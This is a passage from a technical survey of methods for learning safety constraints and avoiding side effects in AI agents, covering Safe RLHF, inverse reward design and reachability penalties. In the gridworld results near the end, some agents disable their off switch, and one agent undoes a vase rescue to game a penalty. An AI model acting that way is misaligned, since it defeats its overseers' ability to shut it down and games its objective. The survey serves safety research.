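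They also prove that, for agents of this kind, a learned reward is guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under new budgets and slightly different transition probabilities only if it equals the true reward plus a constant. A reward altered by shaping does not meet this condition, because the amount shaping adds depends on where each action leads. One remedy is to consider only rewards built from a few known features, provided that no combination of those features can reproduce shaping or a cost function.

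The same ambiguity affects learned costs, since shaping a cost changes the expected cost of every policy by the same amount. Kim and colleagues say demonstrations determine the cost function up to its scale if there are as many distinct expert policies as state-action pairs, all exactly at the limit. For a 10×10 grid with four moves, that is 400 policies. Even then, no demonstration in the same environment could rule out a shaped version of the cost. Kim and colleagues consider full identification too ambitious anyway, because a constraint needs to be right only where new tasks are likely to take the agent.

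When both the rewards and the constraint are unknown, the two ambiguities combine. Shah and colleagues compare groups with different tastes, so their method can infer little if everybody wants similar things. Lindner and colleagues can keep a guarantee because they avoid estimating the rewards.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even with plenty of demonstrations from many tasks, the learned constraint may cover more states than the designer expects. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that it tends to include the states from which failure is unavoidable, as well as the failure itself. Control engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube. In the kitchen, it would include both a broken plate and a plate falling towards a stone floor.

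A policy that never fails never enters a state from which failure is certain. For example, a policy that never breaks a plate never drops one where it cannot be caught. Conversely, a policy that avoids every state from which failure is certain never fails. Forbidding the failure and forbidding the whole tube therefore permit the same policies, so demonstrations cannot show which rule the experts followed. A method that marks whatever safe experts never visit will mark the whole tube. Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the method recovers exactly this tube if the demonstrations cover every other state.

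The tube depends on what the robot can do. A car driving towards a tree at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and 20 metres if they are half as strong. The tree is the same in both cases, but the constraint learned from the car with weaker brakes forbids that speed anywhere within 20 metres of the tree.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car and a round obstacle. One version of the car could steer and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. They learned a constraint for each version from about 200 tasks and compared it with the tube that a numerical solver computed from the car's equations of motion. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the less agile car had the larger one. Most errors came from places the demonstrations covered poorly. For the agile car, the tube nearly matched the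 obstacle, which may explain why earlier researchers working with agile robots had not noticed the difference between the two.

This affects transfer between robots. If the car with strong brakes uses the constraint from the car with weak brakes, it must slow down 20 metres before the tree when 10 would be enough. It is safe but too cautious, and in a narrow street it might have no permitted route.

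In the other direction, the car with weak brakes receives a constraint that forbids its speed only within 10 metres. This is enough if the car plans ahead, because the only way to keep out of that zone is to start braking at 20 metres. It is not enough for a filter that waits until the next step would enter the zone, since by then the car can no longer stop. (Qadri and colleagues expect excess caution when a constraint passes from a moderately agile robot to a clumsier one. If the clumsier robot's tube contains the other, though, any policy that keeps it out of its own tube also satisfies the borrowed constraint, so it should lose nothing.)

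They suggest learning a constraint from each of several robots with different abilities and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. For the two cars, this leaves the 10-metre zone, and adding cars with better brakes would shrink it towards the tree. Another option is to learn the constraint from features that do not depend on the robot. Their paper includes no experiments on either idea.

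### Safety filters learned from demonstrations

If the robot stays the same, it is an advantage for a learned constraint to also cover states from which failure is unavoidable. The shields built from written rules needed a model and a backwards search to find the states from which an agent can stay safe, and demonstrations can supply an estimate of the same set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses such an estimate to build a safety filter, which corrects a controller's commands when they would lead to danger.

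Their filter relies on a control barrier function B, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. At every moment, the filter requires:

> rate of change of B + α × B ≥ 0

Here α is a positive constant. Suppose B is a robot's distance from an obstacle in metres and α is 1 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, up to half a metre per second when it is half a metre away, and not at all when the distance is zero. Of the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's original command.

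Yang and Sibai assume that the expert follows a known controller except where safety requires something else. They also assume known equations of motion. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Run the controller without a filter and use the current constraint to label each state it visits as safe or unsafe.
2. Train a neural network on these labels to act as the barrier function.
3. Run the controller with the new filter, compare the result with the demonstrations, and update the constraint to mark states that the filtered controller visits and the expert does not.

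Training the barrier function in every round is slow, so for robots with few controls, the researchers also tried testing a grid of possible commands against the learned constraint and training the barrier function only once, at the end.

Yang and Sibai tested the method on a simple moving robot, a car, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that had to avoid the ground. It outperformed two earlier ways of learning barrier functions from demonstrations, and performed nearly as well as a filter trained on the same data with the true safety labels. The earlier methods treat states at the edge of the demonstrations, or the results of actions the expert was unlikely to take, as unsafe. Yang and Sibai can be more selective because they know where the controller would have gone without the danger.

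The demonstrations in these tests came from the same controllers, corrected by hand-designed barrier functions, so the expert behaved as the method assumes. A human pilot might leave the controller's route for reasons other than safety, such as saving battery or getting a better view, and the method would then mark part of the original route as unsafe. An exact barrier function guarantees safety, but the learned filter uses a neural network that only approximates one, so it lacks that guarantee.

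## Safe RLHF: learning a safety constraint from comparisons

Comparing two attempts takes less skill than giving a demonstration. A person who couldn't write a good answer to a chemistry question may still see which of two answers is more helpful, and which would be more useful for poisoning someone. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced Safe RLHF, a method for training language models that learns a constraint from such judgements. They asked people separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful.

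### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Safe RLHF extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to fit language models to human preferences. RLHF has three stages:

1. Engineers train a language model on example prompts with good answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer.
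3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps it close to the model from stage 1, because the quality of the answers drops if the model pursues the score alone.

In MDP terms, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and a whole answer usually counts as one action.

Stage 2 needs a formula that links scores to choices. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model:

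> P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

People choose A half the time if the scores are equal, 73% of the time if A's score is 1 higher, and 95% of the time if it is 3 higher. This is the maximum entropy model for a choice between two options.

### Why one question mixes two motives

Suppose raters at the river say only whether they prefer a run over the short bridge or the long one. The short bridge gets 4 more points for speed, and the raters subtract 3 for its danger. It then scores 1 point higher than the long bridge, so they choose it about 73% of the time.

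Raters who value the extra speed at 1 and ignore the danger would give the same answers, as would raters who value the speed at 100 and the danger at 99. Asking more people measures the 73% more precisely but does not show which pair of numbers is right. The right pair matters when circumstances change. For a traveller who cares half as much about speed, the short bridge scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the long bridge is better. An agent that attributed the whole difference to speed would calculate 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and take the short bridge.

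With separate questions about speed and danger, 98% of answers favour the short bridge for speed and 95% call it more dangerous. Applying the formula to these percentages recovers the original values, 4 for speed and 3 for danger. Comparing two equally safe routes would also reveal the value of speed, but two answers from a language model seldom differ in only one respect.

Dai and colleagues found that separate questions also made raters agree more often. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harm, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. A model trained on overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

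### The cost model and its zero point

Safe RLHF trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer gets the higher reward, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks gets the lower cost.

Comparisons determine only differences in cost. Assigning two answers costs of 5 and 2 predicts the same choices as assigning them 1 and −2. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own zero point, and a budget would then have no clear meaning.

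The raters therefore also label each answer as harmful or harmless, much as people label single runs in TraCeS. They check it against 14 categories, including violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and call it harmless only if it poses no risk in any of them. Dai and colleagues treat the label as a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the border, which has a cost of 0:

> P(raters label the answer harmful) = σ(cost of the answer)

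An answer with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being labeled harmful, and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% chance.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so Dai and colleagues limited the average:

> maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

Safe RLHF handles the constraint with the Lagrangian method, as in Safety Gym. The budget d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Harmless answers have negative costs here and can offset harmful ones, so even a budget of zero is a soft constraint.

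### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Each round had four steps:

1. Collect prompts. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still led to harmful answers.
2. Generate three to six answers per prompt, which gives 3 to 15 pairs for the raters to compare.
3. Train new reward and cost models.
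4. Train the language model with both.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The researchers also compared the original and final models using Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess.

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 364 points | 238 points |
| GPT-4 | 245 points | 268 points |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 238 points means winning about 80% of comparisons, and a lead of 364 means winning about 89%. These are large gains, but the researchers assembled the test prompts themselves, partly from their own attacks on the models, and each conversation was only a single question and answer.

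They also tried subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, with seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better but still did worse than Safe RLHF, in which the weight changes during training.

The cost model is the weaker part of the system. A version trained on data from all three rounds matched the raters' judgments on 70% of harm comparisons and 86% of harm labels. The language model can therefore satisfy the learned constraint and still give answers that people would call harmful.

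### Testing the average on new prompts

A model may also appear to meet its budget because the sample of answers happened to be harmless. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety test on prompts they have kept out of training. They first train the model with a stricter limit, which leaves a margin for sampling error. They then compute an upper bound from the held-out prompts:

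> upper bound = average cost + t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, n is the number of answers, and t depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound exceeds the budget, the method reports that it found no solution.

Suppose the budget is 0, the average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 2. At 90% confidence, t is about 1.3. With 100 answers the bound is 0.06, so the model fails. With 400 answers and the same average, the bound is −0.07 and the model passes.

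In 30 trials with a small language model at 90% confidence, the method never returned a model whose average cost was over budget. If its true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes would have only a 4% chance. But every model passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%. It also preferred them for helpfulness, by 55% to 30%.

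The guarantee covers only the learned cost, so it doesn't protect against harm the cost model misses. It also depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts, but people who want harmful answers will try new wording. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model without the harmful and harmless labels, so nothing in their data ties a cost of zero to the border between harmful and harmless answers. This makes it hard to say what an average cost below zero guarantees.

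### When the learned average is too low

A cost model can rank runs correctly and still underestimate the cost of the worst ones. Papadimitriou and Brown showed this with three paths on a small grid, one good, one bad and one slightly worse than the bad one. Even with all three pairwise comparisons, the standard model did not learn that the good path was much better than the other two.

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose for robots and other control tasks is a "dead zone" above the border. The cost model must give unsafe runs a cost above a positive number δ, where the standard method requires only a cost above 0:

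> P(unsafe label) = σ(cost − δ), for runs that people label unsafe

During training, the upward push on an unsafe run's cost is 1 − σ(cost − δ). For a run with a cost of 1, the push is 0.27 without a dead zone (δ = 0) and 0.50 with δ = 1. The dead zone therefore leads to higher costs for unsafe runs, which raises the average cost.

Training starts with stored comparisons and labels, so people have less to do while the agent learns. People later provide small batches of new labels, and the method adjusts δ to bring the predicted share of unsafe runs closer to the labelled share. It also trains the cost model to spread out its costs, since nearly equal costs give the agent little guidance.

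The table shows the true average cost on three navigation tasks, with the return in brackets. PPO-Lagrangian was given the true cost, and the other methods had to learn it.

| Task and limit | PPO-Lagrangian | Standard comparison model | RLSF | Dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) | 18.5 (23.4) |
| Push a box, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) | 34.9 (3.2) |
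| Press buttons, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) | 37.5 (8.7) |

Across six tasks, three of which involved running, the standard comparison model exceeded the limit on five and the dead-zone method on none. Tightening the standard model's budget by hand also reduced its cost, but with a worse balance between cost and reward. A designer who doesn't know the true limit wouldn't know how far to tighten the budget.

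In a preliminary test on a language model with about a billion parameters, the new method was about as helpful as Safe RLHF and had a higher win rate for harmlessness (82% compared with 77%).

The dead zone corrects the average cost but does not measure how bad the worst runs are. Two agents can have the same share of unsafe runs and very different average costs, so matching that share does not guarantee the right δ. On two navigation tasks, setting δ to 2 made the agent too cautious. Li and colleagues also assume that people's feedback contains no mistakes.

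### Rare but severe harm

Even with correct costs, a soft constraint can permit rare disasters. Suppose 99 of every 100 answers have a cost of −1, and the other one leaks somebody's medical records and has a cost of 50. The average is −0.49, which is within a budget of 0. The high-confidence method would not help, since it also limits only the average.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. They sort both models' answers by cost and compare them rank by rank. The new model must do at least as well as the reference at every rank, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. If the reference has 99 answers with a cost of 1 and a worst answer with a cost of 5, the leaking model fails because its worst answer has a cost of 50.

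The constraint used in training is weaker. It averages the improvements over all ranks, counting ranks where the new model is worse as zero, and requires the average to exceed a threshold. The leaking model improves 99 of its 100 answers by 2 each, so its average is 1.98 and it would pass a threshold of 1. Designers can reduce this problem by giving more weight to the worst answers. With all the weight on the worst 1%, the leaking model shows no improvement and fails.

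In experiments, the new method produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF and remained competitive in helpfulness. It also did better on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. But it can guard against severe harm only if the cost model scores that harm as severe.

They note that a medical service may need a stricter limit than a general assistant. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answers, without changing the model.

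### How many ratings a guarantee needs

Another way to avoid errors in the reward and cost models is to not use them. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) has raters compare runs for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and estimates the differences between runs directly from their choices. For example, if 73 of 100 raters prefer one run to another, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a difference of about 1. Raters also judge whether single runs are acceptable, and the algorithm uses these judgments to adjust the Lagrange multiplier.

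They prove that the average loss of reward and the average violation over training are each at most a constant times:

> 1/√T + L √(ln M / M) + γᴴ / (1 − γ)

The first term shrinks as the number of updates T increases, the second as the number M of raters per question increases, and the third as the run length H increases. L measures how strongly an error in the share of raters affects the estimated difference.

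This algorithm needs comparisons for every state and action. The test problem had only 10 states and 4 actions, but asking 64 simulated raters two questions about each of the 40 state-action pairs took 5,120 judgements per update. A language model has far too many states for this. A second algorithm compares runs of the current policy with runs of a slightly altered one, so it needs fewer comparisons per update. But halving its first error term takes 16 times as many updates, compared with 4 times for the first algorithm, and it converged much more slowly in the test.

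The guarantee also allows individual policies, including the altered ones, to break the constraint during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps every policy it runs within the constraints.

### When nobody separated the motives

Many existing comparison datasets contain only overall preferences from people with different goals. Lin and Brown look for a way to apply these people's shared standard of safety to a new task.

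A single reward model learned from all the comparisons can be added to the new task's reward, but it also reflects the goals of whoever supplied the most data. Suppose 80% of the raters at the river are commuters who prefer the long bridge, 20% are tourists who prefer a scenic ferry, and everyone rejects the short bridge. The learned reward correctly ranks the short bridge last, but it may also steer a sightseeing robot away from the ferry. Lin and Brown prove that if one group's share of the data is large enough, the learned ranking matches that group's preferences completely.

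Their method instead restricts the agent to behaviour of which some group would approve:

1. A neural network reads each user's comparisons and summarises that user's apparent goal as a short code.
2. For each code, the method trains a skill, which is a policy that behaves as such a user would like.
3. For a new task, a higher-level policy learns which skill to use at each moment. It pursues only the new task's reward.

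This works because every skill avoids what all the users reject, even though it doesn't separate safety from the users' other motives. The table shows averages over six simulated tasks. A reward of 1 equals the reward of an agent that knows the true safety rule, and a cost of 1 equals the cost of an agent that ignores safety.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
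| Task reward plus learned reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, two versions | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| Separate safety comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The last row supports the choice made in Safe RLHF, since asking about safety separately gave the best balance. Skills are useful when nobody was asked about safety separately. They were also less sensitive to unequal data than the combined reward was. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, average reward and cost each worsened by less than 0.02 with skills, compared with at least 0.1 with the combined reward.

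All the comparisons came from simulated users, and safety got worse when the researchers flipped some answers at random. The method also wouldn't protect an agent that learned from the raters who valued speed at 4 and danger at 3. Those raters usually preferred the short bridge, so the agent would learn to use it.

### When raters disagree about harm

People may not share a standard of safety, and the comparison model does not distinguish such disagreement from uncertainty. If 60% of raters firmly consider one answer more harmful and 40% firmly consider the other more harmful, the learned difference in cost is about 0.4. The difference would be the same if every rater were unsure and leaned slightly towards considering the first answer more harmful.

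In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters disagreed most about prompts of medium to fairly high harm. One such prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often reports in cases of self-harm, a question that could come from a nurse or from someone in danger. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so people probably disagree less about everyday requests.

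They respond by predicting each person's ratings separately, which was significantly more accurate than using one standard for everyone. This makes sense for crude jokes or upsetting descriptions, which mainly affect the reader. Individual ratings are a poor basis for limits that protect other people, since a stalker's view of harm should not decide whether a model helps find someone's address.

Dai and colleagues reduced disagreement among raters by keeping 70 of about 200 candidates, all of whom matched the research team's answers at least 90% of the time. This also means that the constraint partly reflects the research team's own standard.

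Some disagreement has a simpler cause, such as a rater misreading the instructions or a policy being unclear. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models how individual raters judge safety to distinguish these cases from real differences of opinion. Better training can fix misreadings, and unclear policies can be reworded. If people really do disagree about what is harmful, someone has to decide whose standard the model should follow.

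## Unseen lava and a vase in the way: hazards nobody mentioned

Raters can only judge harms that appear in the answers they compare. A robot may face a danger that nobody labelled, forbade or showed it how to avoid, because nobody thought of it. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers proposed three ways to make up for the missing information: the robot could draw on the circumstances in which the designer wrote the reward, draw on the state in which it finds a room, or avoid disruption by default. They tested these ideas mostly in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds divided into squares.

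### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes to a field of lava, which Alice's reward doesn't penalize. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

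To address this, they treat the written reward as evidence about the reward Alice intended. She could have intended any reward that favours the same behaviour in the places she had in mind, including one with a heavy penalty for lava.

Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each type of terrain. Let w stand for a possible set of intended weights, and φ̃ for the average feature totals when the robot follows the written reward in the training world. Then:

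> P(w | written reward, training world) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written. This is the maximum entropy model again, applied to a person who chooses a reward instead of a route.

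Suppose the training world has two routes, one over four dirt cells and one over four grass cells. Alice chooses between two rewards, one for each route, and writes the one that sends the robot over the dirt. If each dirt cell is worth −1 to her and each grass cell −2, the routes are worth −4 and −8. With β = 1, she writes the dirt reward with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸), or 0.98. If the cell values are swapped, the probability is 0.02. The table adds three possible values for a lava cell and gives all six combinations equal prior probability.

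| Intended value of a lava cell | Probability, if Alice dislikes grass more | Probability, if Alice dislikes dirt more |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.327 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 0.327 | 0.006 |
| +10 | 0.327 | 0.006 |

The written reward provides strong evidence about grass but none about lava, because the training world contained no lava. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero and drops out of the formula.

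### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot off the lava. Suppose it can go straight to the target over one dirt cell and two lava cells, or take a detour over six dirt cells. Here are the values of both routes under the three likely rewards.

| Intended value of a lava cell | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −21 | −6 |
| 0 | −1 | −6 |
| +10 | 19 | −6 |
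| Average | −1 | −6 |
| Worst case | −21 | −6 |

A robot that maximises the average goes straight through the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample many plausible weights and choose the route with the best worst case:

> maximise over routes the minimum over sampled w of w·φ(route)

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same effect with a reward learned from demonstrations. In a gridworld with one tile of unknown reward, the average value was 8.0 for crossing the tile and 5.2 for going round. Subtracting two standard deviations from the rewards lowered the value of crossing to 2.7, and the agent went round.

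Worst-case planning worked better when the robot picked the worst weights separately for each step. If it picks once for the whole route, a single sample of the weights has to assign a low value to every type of terrain, and few samples do.

The method also needs a reference point. Without one, an option whose features the software happens to encode as zeros is worth 0 under every sample, so a cautious planner picks it unless the alternative is worth more than 0 under every sample. Of three reference points, the average features from training worked best.

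### Results in Lavaland

The researchers trained the robot on maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, then tested it on maps with 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava as a separate type of terrain. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. In both versions, the robot touched lava in fewer runs with inverse reward design than with the literal reward.

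Two harder versions gave the robot only 50 numerical readings for each cell. In one, the researchers fitted the reward directly to readings from dirt, grass and the target, and the results were about as good as before. In the other, a classifier had to label every cell as one of those three. All methods did much worse, because the classifier could label lava as the target, which removed most of the evidence that the terrain was unfamiliar before the robot planned its route.

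A cautious robot avoids good surprises too. If the unfamiliar cells are worth +10 each, the robot scores 25 points less by taking the detour, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. They suggest that the robot ask the designer about unfamiliar things, which seems more useful than any fixed degree of caution. Their experiments included no human designers. They also approximated Z(w), because computing it requires solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written.

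Later work used different evidence about the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combines them, which designers found easier than writing one reward for all the environments. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the worst-case planning but needs no record of the training world. It assumes a certain correlation between the true reward and the written one, and trains the agent against the worst reward consistent with that correlation. This gave more consistent results than an earlier method, but somebody has to supply the correlation.

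*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that inverse reward design assumes the reward was right in training. If a vase stood in the training room and Alice forgot about it, the robot would treat a route through the vase as behaviour she approved of.

### What an intact vase reveals

Even if nobody tells a robot to avoid a vase, the state of the room may be evidence that it should. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually been using a room before a robot arrives. If Alice had walked through the room without caring about the vase, she would probably have broken it, so the intact vase suggests that she walked around it.

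This is inference from demonstrations when nobody recorded the demonstration. The robot sees only the final state, so it considers every past that could have led there:

> P(state | θ) = sum of P(run | θ) over all past runs that end in that state

Here θ contains the weights of Alice's reward, and the causal entropy model gives the probability of each run. The algorithm looks for the weights that best explain the state. It adds the resulting reward to a multiple of the task reward, and the robot plans using the sum.

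Suppose the direct route takes 3 steps and breaks the vase, the way round takes 5, and Alice loses 1 point per step. If she is indifferent to the vase, she goes round with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. If she would lose 10 points by breaking it, she almost always goes round. After one trip, an intact vase is therefore about 8 times as likely if she cares about it. After three trips, it is about 590 times as likely. A carpet provides no such evidence if it looks the same whether or not she walks on it.

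Shah and colleagues compared their method with two penalties, one for any change to the room's features and one for making states harder to reach. The table shows which methods produced the desired behaviour.

| Situation | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase in the way | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A moving toy train in the way | No | No | Yes | Yes |
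| Apples to collect, with no task reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| A train that needs a battery, included in the task reward | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
| A train that needs a battery, missing from the task reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| A vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

When penalized for any change, the robot immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays in one place. In the battery task, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running, so the state-based method inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running. Both penalties counted using up the last battery as damage, so the robot let the train stop.

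The method failed with the distant vase because Alice would not have gone near it whether or not she cared about it. It succeeded when the robot didn't know where she had started, because the vase would have been in her way from some starting points.

The robot must also assume how long Alice has been active. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much she wants things. For example, if it assumes she spent 100 steps gathering only two apples, it will conclude that she didn't want apples very much.

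These experiments relied on hand-picked features and a complete model of how the world works. Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to make robots interfere with changes that others cause, because it treats the starting state as desirable. The toy train is some evidence against this, though nothing irreversible happened to that train unless the robot interfered. The method also misses things that people value but didn't produce, such as the oxygen in the air.

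Lindner, Shah and colleagues extended the idea from gridworlds to simulated robots in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). They trained neural networks to identify useful features and simulate behaviour backwards in time, and the robots could then reproduce a specific skill from a single state. In a more recent related paper, *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot infers where new objects belong from how a person has arranged a room. However, it uses this evidence to tidy up rather than to identify hazards.

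### A price on disruption

A side-effect penalty requires no evidence about what people want. The agent loses points for changing the world, whatever the change:

> reward for a step = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state used for comparison, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. The reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few steps shouldn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

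Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

> d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s), the reachability of s from x, is 1 if the agent can certainly reach s and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version also gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent could still earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then:

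> penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent divides this penalty by the total it could earn after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a constant λ, and subtracts the product from the task reward. Breaking a vase reduces the return available for every goal that involves the vase, so the designer doesn't need to list vases as valuable. Five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough for this to work.

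### A box in a corner

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced test environments, each with a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that measures what the designer wants. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the quick route scores 45 visible points and 35 hidden points, while the safe route scores 43 of each.

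A simple penalty for being unable to return to the baseline fails here. After pushing the box sideways, the agent can push it back, but then ends up on the wrong side of the box. Both pushes therefore count as irreversible and receive the same maximum penalty.

Relative reachability penalises the corner push more than the sideways push. Suppose the sideways push makes 5% of states unreachable and the corner push 60%. If the penalty applies once per push and β is 10, the quick route, which uses the corner push, is worth 45 − 6 = 39, and the safe route is worth 43 − 0.5 = 42.5. Any β above about 3.6 makes the safe route better. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability and attainable utility both led to near-optimal behaviour in this environment, while the simple penalty failed with every baseline.

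These results make the penalties look better than they are, because the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best hidden performance. A designer who has overlooked a hazard can't measure that performance. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In their gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal, because finishing the task ended the run and so removed all its other options.

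### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline can do more damage than the choice of measure.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How it was at the start | The agent stops changes made by others |
| Inaction | How it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | How it would be if the agent had skipped its last action | A simple comparison misses delayed harm |

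In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with the starting-state baseline took it off the belt.

The inaction baseline avoids this but fails with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off before it falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so every step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each such step. An agent that rescues the vase with 18 steps left scores 50 − 18 = 32 points. If it puts the vase back and lets it break after 2 steps, it scores 50 − 2 = 48, which is 16 points more than if it had kept the vase safe. Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour with several versions of the penalty.

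With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, when it acts, so it gains nothing by breaking the vase afterwards. To catch delayed harm, the agent also has to predict what would happen next if it did nothing more. Otherwise, putting a vase on a moving belt looks harmless. Even with these predictions, doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car counts as no loss by comparison.

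Turner and colleagues tested seven agents in five gridworlds. The only agent to pass all five used attainable utility preservation with stepwise inaction and a perfect model for predicting delayed effects. A version without the model disabled its off switch. So did versions that penalised only losses of ability, because avoiding shutdown counts as a gain. Penalising gains as well fixes this, but it also discourages the agent from making the world better.

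### Larger worlds and recent work

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. Ordinary agents did well at their tasks but caused large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. In an example run, the agent left the existing green cells intact.

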